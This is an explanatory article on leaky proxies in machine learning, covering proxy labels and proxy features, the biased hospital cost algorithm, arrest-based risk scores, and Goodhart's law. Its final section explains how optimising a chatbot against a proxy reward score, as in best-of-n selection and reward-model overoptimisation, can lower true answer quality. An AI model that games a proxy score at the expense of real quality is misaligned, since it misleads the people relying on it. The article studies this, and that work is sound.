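# Leaky proxies in machine learning: how stand-in measures carry unintended information and distort outcomes

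## What are proxies, and in what two ways do they leak?

A proxy is a measured variable that stands in for a quantity that has not been measured. Machine-learning systems learn from recorded examples, and they rely on proxies almost everywhere. A platform can record what its users click but not what interests them, and a health insurer knows what a patient cost last year but only indirectly how ill the patient is. Proxies often work well enough, but a "leaky" proxy causes trouble because it also carries other information, which a model can learn and act on.

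The "For You" feed of the social network X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that when a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and predicts how the user would react to each. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the system multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a fixed weight, adds the products, and sorts posts by the total. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the figures it published in August 2026. Counting only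 replies and likes under the 2023 weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like scores 0.295. A post with a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like scores about 0.218 and ranks lower, although the user is six times as likely to like it. A separate term lowers the score of posts that the user will probably mark as unwanted, but angry and grateful replies add equally to the score.

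In the other case, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained a classifier to tell pictures of women from pictures of men in COCO, a large public collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They then covered each person with a solid rectangle and trained the classifier again on what remained. It still separated the two groups with an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases) of 70.8%, where 50% amounts to guessing. "Gender" here means the gender perceived by the people who captioned the photographs, in two categories, so it is itself a proxy.

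### Labels, features and what they stand for

Both systems use supervised models. To build one, developers collect past cases. Each case has *features*, which are the inputs (the pixels of a photograph, the author and topic of a post), and a *label*, which is the answer the model should give (whether the user replied). *Training* adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. The developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training before using it on new cases, which have features but no label yet.

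This procedure refers only to the recorded data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use symbols to describe the gap between these data and the data the designers would ideally have. X and Y are the ideal features and labels, and X̂ and Ŷ are the recorded ones. The designers want a function f from X to Y, but training gives them f̂, which maps X̂ to Ŷ. How close f̂ comes to f depends partly on how X became X̂ and Y became Ŷ, which somebody usually settled well before training, when deciding what to record.

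Many quantities cannot be recorded directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a term from the social sciences, "unobservable constructs", for quantities such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers can only infer these from what they can observe, and every inference rests on assumptions. Many US school districts, for instance, infer how good a teacher is from changes in pupils' test scores. Even income, which looks easy to measure, can be measured wrongly. The paper recounts a flaw that Human Rights Watch reported in Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which totalled a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

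The *true outcome* is the quantity the designers care about, such as medical need or fitness for a job. A *proxy label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict instead. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. A *proxy feature* is an input from which someone could partly or wholly infer a protected attribute.

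### A target that diverges, an input that reveals

A model trained on a proxy label learns to predict that label, including whatever influenced it besides the true outcome. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers whose systems work less well for women. The first engineer's smile detector misses women's smiles because the training data contain too few women, and adding photographs of women helps. The second engineer's model rates job candidates and is trained on scores from human assessors. It rates women lower, but adding more women to the data changes nothing, because the assessors' scores are a proxy for actual qualification and the new scores have the same bias.

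Random error in the scores would matter much less. If the assessors erred without any pattern, their errors would cancel out over enough records, and the model would be roughly the same as one trained on correct scores. Suresh and Guttag go too far in applying this reasoning to features as well as labels, because random error in a feature generally makes it look less informative than it is. Systematic error in a proxy label, called *label bias*, is more damaging. Supervisors who watch one group of factory workers more closely will record more mistakes in that group, even if everyone makes mistakes at the same rate, and the higher count may then seem to justify watching the group even more closely. Arrest records have the same weakness as a measure of crime.

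Even an accurate input can leak unintended information. A correct postcode, for example, may be a good clue to a person's race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) defines proxies in this sense as features that correlate with protected attributes. A single feature may be enough to reveal the attribute, such as the name on a CV, or it may take many in combination, such as a browsing history. Developers who only delete the protected attribute from the inputs, an approach called *fairness through unawareness*, therefore usually leave much of the information in place.

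The two failures differ in the role a variable plays in the system, not in the kind of variable it is. Viewing time is a proxy label in a feed that learns to predict it. It becomes a proxy feature if an advertiser's model takes it as input and it differs between older and younger people.

### How much does an input reveal?

Researchers usually answer this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the features and reporting how well it does. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Suppose a model scores four photographs for "woman", and gives the two women 0.9 and 0.4 and the two men 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a woman and a man, only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

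Some papers print AUC as a percentage, but it is not the percentage of correct answers. Men make up 69.2% of the COCO images that Meister and colleagues used, so a program that always answered "male" would be right 69.2% of the time, yet its AUC would be 0.5. Meister and colleagues point out that AUC does not measure fairness either. A high AUC shows that the information is present in the data, but not whether any model uses it.

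A feature with a low AUC can still reveal a protected attribute for some people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) uses the term *proxy capacity* for the extent to which a protected attribute can be recreated from a feature, and notes that a single value may carry this information even when the feature reveals little about the group overall. If 2% of female applicants and no men list a women's college, the feature barely predicts sex across all applicants (its AUC is 0.51, counting ties as half), but it is conclusive for the women who list the college. The paper's proposed test therefore looks for the most revealing region of a feature and flags the feature if members of the group make up more than a set share of the people in that region.

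### When the error follows the group

The two failures can occur separately, but they do the most damage together. Jacobs and Wallach use height to illustrate the kind of error involved. A recorded height is the true height plus an error, or ĥ = h + ε. When height is measured with a ruler, the errors scatter around zero. But they cite research which found that men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, and that men do so more often and by more.

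Now suppose, with invented figures, that men add 2 cm on average and women 0.5 cm, that the error depends on nothing else, and that somebody trains a model to predict height from the rest of a dating profile, with the stated height as the label. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average label among people who share the same features. That average has two parts:

prediction = (average true height, given the features) + (average error, given the features)

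If the features reveal gender, through first names for example, the second part is 2 cm for men and 0.5 cm for women, and the model passes on the men's exaggeration in full. If the features contained no information about gender, and half the profiles belonged to men, the second part would be 1.25 cm for everyone, so the predictions would be too high by the same amount for both groups. Deleting the gender field does not achieve this while the names remain, and almost everything that helps to predict height is related to gender.

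Ceccon and colleagues tested the combination on Adult, a standard dataset of real records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They left gender out of the inputs, but the other features predicted it with an AUC of 0.93. In the training data, they then relabeled 20% of the women who earned more than $50,000 as lower earners, and they tested the resulting model on unaltered records. The share of high earners whom the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men before the relabeling and 21 points lower after it.

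The same treatment had little effect in Folktables, an employment dataset whose features predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68. The gap stayed at 5 points. Even when the team changed the label of every employed person in the disadvantaged group, the gap rose only to 9 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. The datasets also differ in other ways (the disadvantaged group makes up 32% of Adult and 11% of Folktables), so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence comes from within each dataset. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely correlated with the protected attribute one by one, the false labels widened the gap less and less.

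### Other things that people call leakage

"Leaky proxy" is a descriptive phrase with no settled technical definition, and "leakage" already has several meanings in machine learning.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measures leakage as the accuracy with which a classifier can infer a protected attribute from a dataset's labels or a model's outputs. In the COCO image dataset, photographs of plates show more women than men, so the label "plate" is evidence about the gender of the people in the picture. Given only the lists of objects in the photographs, the classifier identified gender correctly 67.7% of the time in a test with equal numbers of men and women. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows that if a label carries information about another attribute, any system that predicts the label accurately will disclose some of that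 information, however carefully its designers chose the inputs. The paper's example is a model that labels people "Attractive", which reveals something about their gender whenever it predicts that label accurately.

*Data leakage* is a different problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared their data. Ghani, Walsh and Wang, in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, describe it more plainly as giving a model access during training to data that it would not have in use. Test cases may end up in the training set, or the test set may not resemble the population the researchers make claims about. The inputs may also include something that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan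 mention a model for predicting high blood pressure that used whether the patient was on blood-pressure drugs as a feature. They found 294 affected papers across 17 fields, and Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list they maintain, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

The blood-pressure drug is also a proxy, but for the outcome, which explains much of the confusion between data leakage and leaky proxies. Data leakage makes a model look better in testing than it will be in practice, because the helpful information is missing when the model is used on a new patient. A leaky proxy is still available when the decision is made. The applicant's postcode is on the form, so the model continues to use it, and the test results may have been accurate. Ordinary testing does not expose a biased proxy label either, because the test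 cases normally carry the same biased label as the training cases. Ceccon and colleagues could measure the damage only because they had kept a set of records with the original labels.

Finally, the word can refer to the escape of private training data. Google PAIR's *Why Some Models Leak Data* gives the example of a model that learns from players' positions on a football pitch which team would reach a loose ball first at each point. Anyone who sees a map of the model's predictions can work out roughly where the players were standing. *Distribution Inference Risks* (2022), from Microsoft Research, refers to a large body of work showing that models can disclose confidential facts about their training data. These leaks expose the people whose records were used for training, whereas a leaky proxy affects the people the finished model makes predictions about.

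## What happens when a model is trained on a stand-in label?

A model can predict a proxy label accurately and still fail at its intended task. For example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that a risk score widely used in American hospitals rated Black patients as needing no more extra care than considerably healthier White patients. The model, which did not use race as an input, predicted medical costs, and hospitals treated its predictions as a measure of medical need.

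The product was Impact Pro, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Industry estimates suggest that similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can usually study only a commercial model's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, its label and the patients' later health records, so they could find the cause of the bias.

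### How the score allocated care

The hospital used the score to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. They are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Predicting benefit is hard because it means comparing how a patient would fare with and without the programme. Developers therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Obermeyer (2024) later told the US Senate that health datasets have no variable for future health needs either, so the developers predicted future costs instead.

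The model used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict total medical spending the following year. The hospital's system automatically put forward every patient above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who decided whether the programme would help. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015.

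### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was *calibrated* across race, which means that Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. With R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for an average, the condition is:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The condition roughly held when the outcome was cost. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that tested the model against cost, the label it was trained on, would have found little wrong with it.

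The condition did not hold when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor, so the team also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier research suggests that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

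The team then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded health from the year the model predicts, but a real model has to use the previous year's records. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a real model might not reach it.

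### Why the same illness cost less

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on two groups of causes. Poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, who may lack transport or be unable to leave a job or a child. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, doctors' beliefs about Black patients' tolerance of pain, or patients' distrust of the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended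 preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The hospital's data do not show how much each cause contributed, but a model that accurately forecasts spending reproduces the gap whatever its causes.

The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with equally ill White patients. Black patients in the study cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2. Comparing average costs alone would have hidden the shortfall and could have suggested that a cost label favours Black patients.

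The model could reproduce the shortfall in its predictions without inferring patients' race. Its inputs included the previous year's costs, and a patient who received too little care one year is likely to receive too little the next.

### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data to see how much depended on the label. All three used the same method and left out race. One predicted total costs, another predicted "avoidable" costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They tested the models on the third of the data held out from training. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

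| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, but the differences in performance were modest. For example, the group chosen for chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen for cost. Yet the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high in the group chosen for chronic conditions. Developers who compared the labels only on predictive accuracy would have had little reason to expect such a large difference.

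Doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the same enrolment rate for each band of the original score but chosen patients at random within each band, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The team had no contact with the manufacturer until it had finished its analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The team and the manufacturer then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

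### What has changed since 2019

The 84% comes from an experiment. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they hoped to build the improvement into a future version of the product, which does not show that hospitals received it. The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth and asked it to either show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

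*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports that 71% of the US hospitals surveyed used predictive AI in 2024. About 87% of those used it to identify high-risk outpatients, a task similar to Impact Pro's. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Whether these checks detect bias depends on the outcome used, since Impact Pro would have passed a comparison of predicted and actual costs.

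Researchers have also proposed ways to catch bad labels earlier. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, calls for dataset documentation to highlight labels at high risk of bias, including those that use proxy variables. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a statistical test for comparing possible labels. Among high-risk patients, the test showed a clear difference between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but no significant difference when it was chronic conditions.

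But cost remains a common target. According to *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024), programmes that contact at-risk patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, typically rely on models trained to predict high costs. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) likewise say the usual method is to score patients by their predicted cost or their predicted emergency and hospital use.

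Sheth and colleagues also tested an alternative to the older assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. An unconscious patient on a ventilator will cost a great deal but can gain little from a care coordinator, whereas someone who has just started on insulin may gain a lot. In Washington State, one group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. The top thirds of the two rankings shared only 20.4% of their patients. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected (one member-month is one person enrolled for one month).

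A fall of almost half is surprisingly large, and the new ranking may not have caused all of it. Nobody assigned the clinics at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the programme. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Among the 31% of patients who took part, the reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months, which would account for a fall of only about 64 across the whole group. The rest would have to come from people who never took part, so the clinics may have differed in some other way. The low overlap between the rankings is firmer evidence, and it shows that ranking patients by need can select quite different people from ranking them by benefit.

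### When an extra feature makes the prediction worse

Developers who lack a better label often give the model every feature they have, assuming that training will give the useless ones little or no weight. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is biased, an extra feature can improve predictions of the proxy label but worsen predictions of the true outcome.

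Zanger-Tishler and colleagues take their main example from the criminal courts. After an arrest, US judges often consult a risk score when deciding whether to detain the defendant before trial. The score is meant to predict whether the person will commit another crime, but the models learn from records of later arrests and convictions. Arrests depend on the police as well as on the offender. The researchers cite work from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that neighbourhoods with the same level of speeding received different numbers of speeding tickets.

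A small example with invented figures shows how a neighbourhood can mislead a model. Two people have four past arrests each. Ana lives where 20% of offences lead to an arrest, and Ben where 40% do. Their records therefore imply about 20 past offences for Ana (4 ÷ 0.2) and 10 for Ben (4 ÷ 0.4). Past behaviour is an imperfect guide to the future, so a sensible forecast moves each figure towards the average. If the average is 10 offences in both neighbourhoods and the forecast moves each person halfway, Ana's expected offences are 15 and Ben's are 10. Their expected arrests are:

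Ana: 15 × 0.2 = 3

Ben: 10 × 0.4 = 4

A model trained to predict arrests will give Ben the higher score if its inputs include both people's neighbourhoods. That ranking is correct for arrests but reversed for offending. Without the neighbourhoods, the model would give them the same score, which would miss the difference in offending but not reverse it.

### The theorem

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the proxy label. X stands for the features already in the model, and Z for the feature that the developers might add. Both possible models predict the proxy, because training has nothing else to work with:

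Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X]

Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]

Theorem 1 compares their mean squared errors (MSE) against the true outcome Y:

MSE(Ŷ_XZ) − MSE(Ŷ_X) = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

If the right-hand side is positive, adding Z makes the predictions worse. "Var" is the variance, a measure of spread. The difference between the first two terms is how much Z improves the prediction of the proxy, which is never negative. "Cov" is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same X, the larger model gives higher predictions to those with higher true outcomes. If it tends to give them lower predictions, the right-hand side is positive and the smaller model is better.

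The corollary turns this into a rule for a single feature that enters the model linearly, so that Ŷ_XZ = f(X) + cZ, where f(X) is the part that depends on X and c is the weight on Z. Developers should leave Z out if

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs,

or if the first is zero and Z affects the prediction at all. In words, a feature should go when, given the other features, it is correlated in one direction with the proxy label and in the other with the true outcome. In the example, among people with the same number of past arrests, heavier policing goes with more future arrests and fewer future offences.

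A feature should be dropped if its covariances with the true outcome and the proxy have opposite signs, but Theorem 1 implies that some features with matching signs should be dropped too. In the linear case, the first two terms equal c² × E[Var(Z | X)] and the last equals 2c × E[Cov(Y, Z | X)], so Z helps only if its covariance with the true outcome has the same sign as its covariance with the proxy and is more than half as large. A feature with matching signs can still do harm if training on the proxy gives it too much weight.

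The difference is substantial in the simulated population that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use as an illustration (formulas in an earlier version of the paper, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023). The neighbourhood affects arrests directly, through policing, with a strength of 0.4, and affects criminal behaviour with a strength of β. When β is zero, the neighbourhood's covariance, given past arrests, is 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending. The covariance with offending turns positive once β passes about 0.09, but the model without the neighbourhood stays more accurate until β reaches about 0.38, almost the strength of the direct effect on arrests.

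None of this applies when the errors in the label are random. Random errors average out in training, so an extra feature that improves the model's predictions of the proxy improves its predictions of the true outcome by the same amount. The usual advice to include every available feature is sound unless the errors depend on the features.

### Testing the rule on arrests and hospital costs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the result to records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their smaller model predicted rearrest from a person's age and number of past arrests. The larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated it with the formula

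Pr(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. The researchers varied ρ, which sets how the district relates to offending among people of the same age with the same record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of offending outside a heavily policed district. If ρ is −0.5, the chance inside one is 31%.

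The smaller model ranked people more accurately by simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the larger model did so when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice between them therefore depends on ρ, which cannot be determined from arrest records. The research on drug deliveries and speeding makes a negative value plausible wherever behaviour differs little between districts, but it does not show that this is true of this county.

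For their medical case study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of hospital data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which imitates the statistical patterns in the real records without exposing any patient. They trained two models on it, both with future cost as the label. The larger model used all 150 available features, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic information. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

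Developers who have to use a cost label can therefore limit the harm by withholding the features that mainly explain spending. The experiment removed 22 features at once, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. Past costs are an obvious candidate, because they reflect earlier gaps in care and pass them on to the forecast.

### Modelling the error in the label

Even when a proxy is the only label available, training directly on it assumes that its errors are unrelated to the features. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose replacing this hidden assumption with an explicit one. Their *measurement models* treat the true outcome as unknown and describe how it gives rise to the recorded label.

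For arrests, with Z again standing for the level of policing in a neighbourhood, the model has two main parts:

offending = βZ + random variation

arrests = αZ + γ × offending + random variation

In simulations, this model predicted offending better than both regressions that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had compared, for every value of β. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true outcomes. Its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood, whereas both regressions systematically overestimated or underestimated offending depending on where people lived. Dropping a feature can improve overall accuracy without removing these systematic errors.

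However, the simulation gave the measurement model a large advantage, because Mikhaeil and colleagues centred its *priors* for β and γ on the true values. A prior is a range of values that the model treats as plausible from the start. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that policing is related to arrests with a total strength of α + βγ, and only this total can be estimated from arrest records. Suppose γ is 0.4. If α is 0.40 and β is 0, the total is 0.40 and the neighbourhood has no effect on offending. If α is 0.32 and β is 0.2, the total is still 0.40, but the neighbourhood affects offending. Both accounts fit any set of arrest records equally well, so choosing between them requires information from outside the data, which the priors supplied. When the researchers supplied wrong values for either β or γ, accuracy fell. A wrong β also brought back errors that varied with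 the neighbourhood.

An estimated 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes have no diagnosis, compared with 16% of insured ones. Suppose that 14% of people in each group have diabetes. Doctors will then have diagnosed about 9.9% of the uninsured and 11.8% of the insured, and a model trained on diagnoses will wrongly predict that uninsured people are at lower risk.

Mikhaeil and colleagues tested this on a national health survey that records both diagnoses and measured blood sugar. Ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and including insurance status made its predictions worse. Their measurement model assumed that diabetes must be more severe for an uninsured person to be diagnosed, and its estimates closely matched those of a model trained on the true outcomes. Accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but the correction matters more to a clinic that tests everyone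 above a certain level of risk, because underestimates would cause it to miss people who should be tested.

The correction worked because earlier researchers had measured blood sugar in people without a diagnosis, and so could estimate how many cases doctors miss in each group. No comparable test exists for crime. Surveys of self-reported offences are another proxy and have their own errors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise developers to measure the true outcome for a small part of the population if possible, even if the sample is too small for training, and use those measurements to decide which features to keep. Where that is impossible, both teams recommend repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions to see how much the predictions change. Mikhaeil and colleagues add that correcting a label may require information about a protected attribute, which can conflict with discrimination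 law.

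## Why does a proxy get worse once a system is optimised for it?

The hospital in the last section acted mainly on the highest risk scores, and most systems that use a proxy work in a similar way. A feed shows the few posts with the best predicted engagement, and developers adjust a chatbot until its answers score as highly as possible. A proxy that is accurate overall can be much less accurate among the highest-scoring cases.

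A proxy that gets worse once a system is optimised for it is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that whether this is true depends largely on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

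### How selection picks out error

Suppose every item's proxy score is its true value plus an error, like the recorded heights in the first section. Here the error is unrelated to the value. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, and the value has a standard deviation of 1. A system keeps the 1% of items with the highest proxy scores.

Without any error, the selected items would have a mean value of 2.67, which is the average of the top 1% of a standard bell curve. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy's standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and the selected items have a mean proxy score of 2.67 × 1.41 = 3.77. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is value. With means of zero, it becomes:

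expected value = proxy score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Both variances are 1, so half of the selected items' mean score is value, 1.88, and the other half is error. Errors average zero across all items, but an item with a large positive error is more likely to reach the top 1%. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the mean proxy score of the selected items rises to 5.96, but only a fifth of that, 1.19, is value.

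### A small leak grows at the top

A leaky proxy adds an error that depends on which group an item belongs to. Suppose two groups of items are equally large and equally valuable, and the random error still has a standard deviation of 1. If every proxy score in one group is raised by 0.5, an item from that group outscores an item from the other 60% of the time.

The advantage is larger among the selected items. To keep 1% of all items, the system must set its cut-off at 3.59. For the favoured group, this is (3.59 − 0.5) / 1.41 = 2.18 standard deviations above its mean, and 1.44% of the group's items exceed it. For the other group, it is 3.59 / 1.41 = 2.54 standard deviations above its mean, and only 0.56% exceed it. The favoured group's share of the selection is therefore 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.56), or 72%. This share keeps growing as the selection becomes stricter.

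| Items kept | Mean value with no error | Mean value, error of 1 | Mean value, error of 2 | Favoured group's share, error of 1 and leak of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 65% |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 72% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.38 | 1.51 | 77% |

The leak barely changes the average quality of what the system selects. In the top 1%, it lowers the mean value from 1.88 to 1.86, so developers who check only average quality would probably miss it. But it disadvantages the other group, whose items have to be better to be selected. Its selected items have a mean value of 2.02, compared with 1.80 for those from the favoured group. The retrained hospital models also differed far more in whom they selected than in accuracy.

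### When more selection lowers value

In the table, stricter selection always raises the mean value, although more slowly than it would without error. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot make the mean value fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every item cannot do so either, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

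Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the value. If the two are jointly normal, which means that any relationship between them is a straight line, the mean value of items that score above a high cut-off m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the value, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the value and the proxy. As long as the two are positively correlated overall, raising the cut-off raises the value. The value can fall only if the relationship is different at the extreme.

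A proxy can get worse under optimisation when its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a proxy that is the sum of a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. If only items that score above a cut-off are selected, raising the cut-off at first raises their mean value. Once the cut-off is far above 1, only items with a huge error can pass it, and an item worth 0.9 needs a slightly smaller error than an item worth 0.1. Under a power law, the smaller error is only a little more likely, so the mean value falls back to 0.5, as if the items had been chosen at random. Under a bell curve, it would be much more likely, so good items would still dominate.

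Majka and El-Mhamdi roughly estimate that, in this case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 becomes counterproductive when the system keeps fewer than about 14% of items. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The result reverses if the value has a heavier tail than the error. The highest scores then come mostly from exceptional items, and the proxy works well even under very strict selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, which cannot be determined from the theory.

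The value also falls if large errors occur mainly in low-value items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of value but has a heavier tail where the value is low. Stricter selection then lowers the mean value of the selected items without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, items with large errors nearly always have a low value, and the mean falls towards the minimum value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because an error of a given size then implies an even lower value. The effect of selection therefore depends on which items have the large errors, as well as on how heavy the error's tail is.

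*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that is strongest in answer C. Across the chatbot's usual answers, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.88. If the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, mean quality rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four, because the system picks A more often in place of B. With more answers, C is more likely to be among them, and it always scores highest when it is. With 100 answers, mean quality falls to 0.47, far below the 0.74 with no selection.

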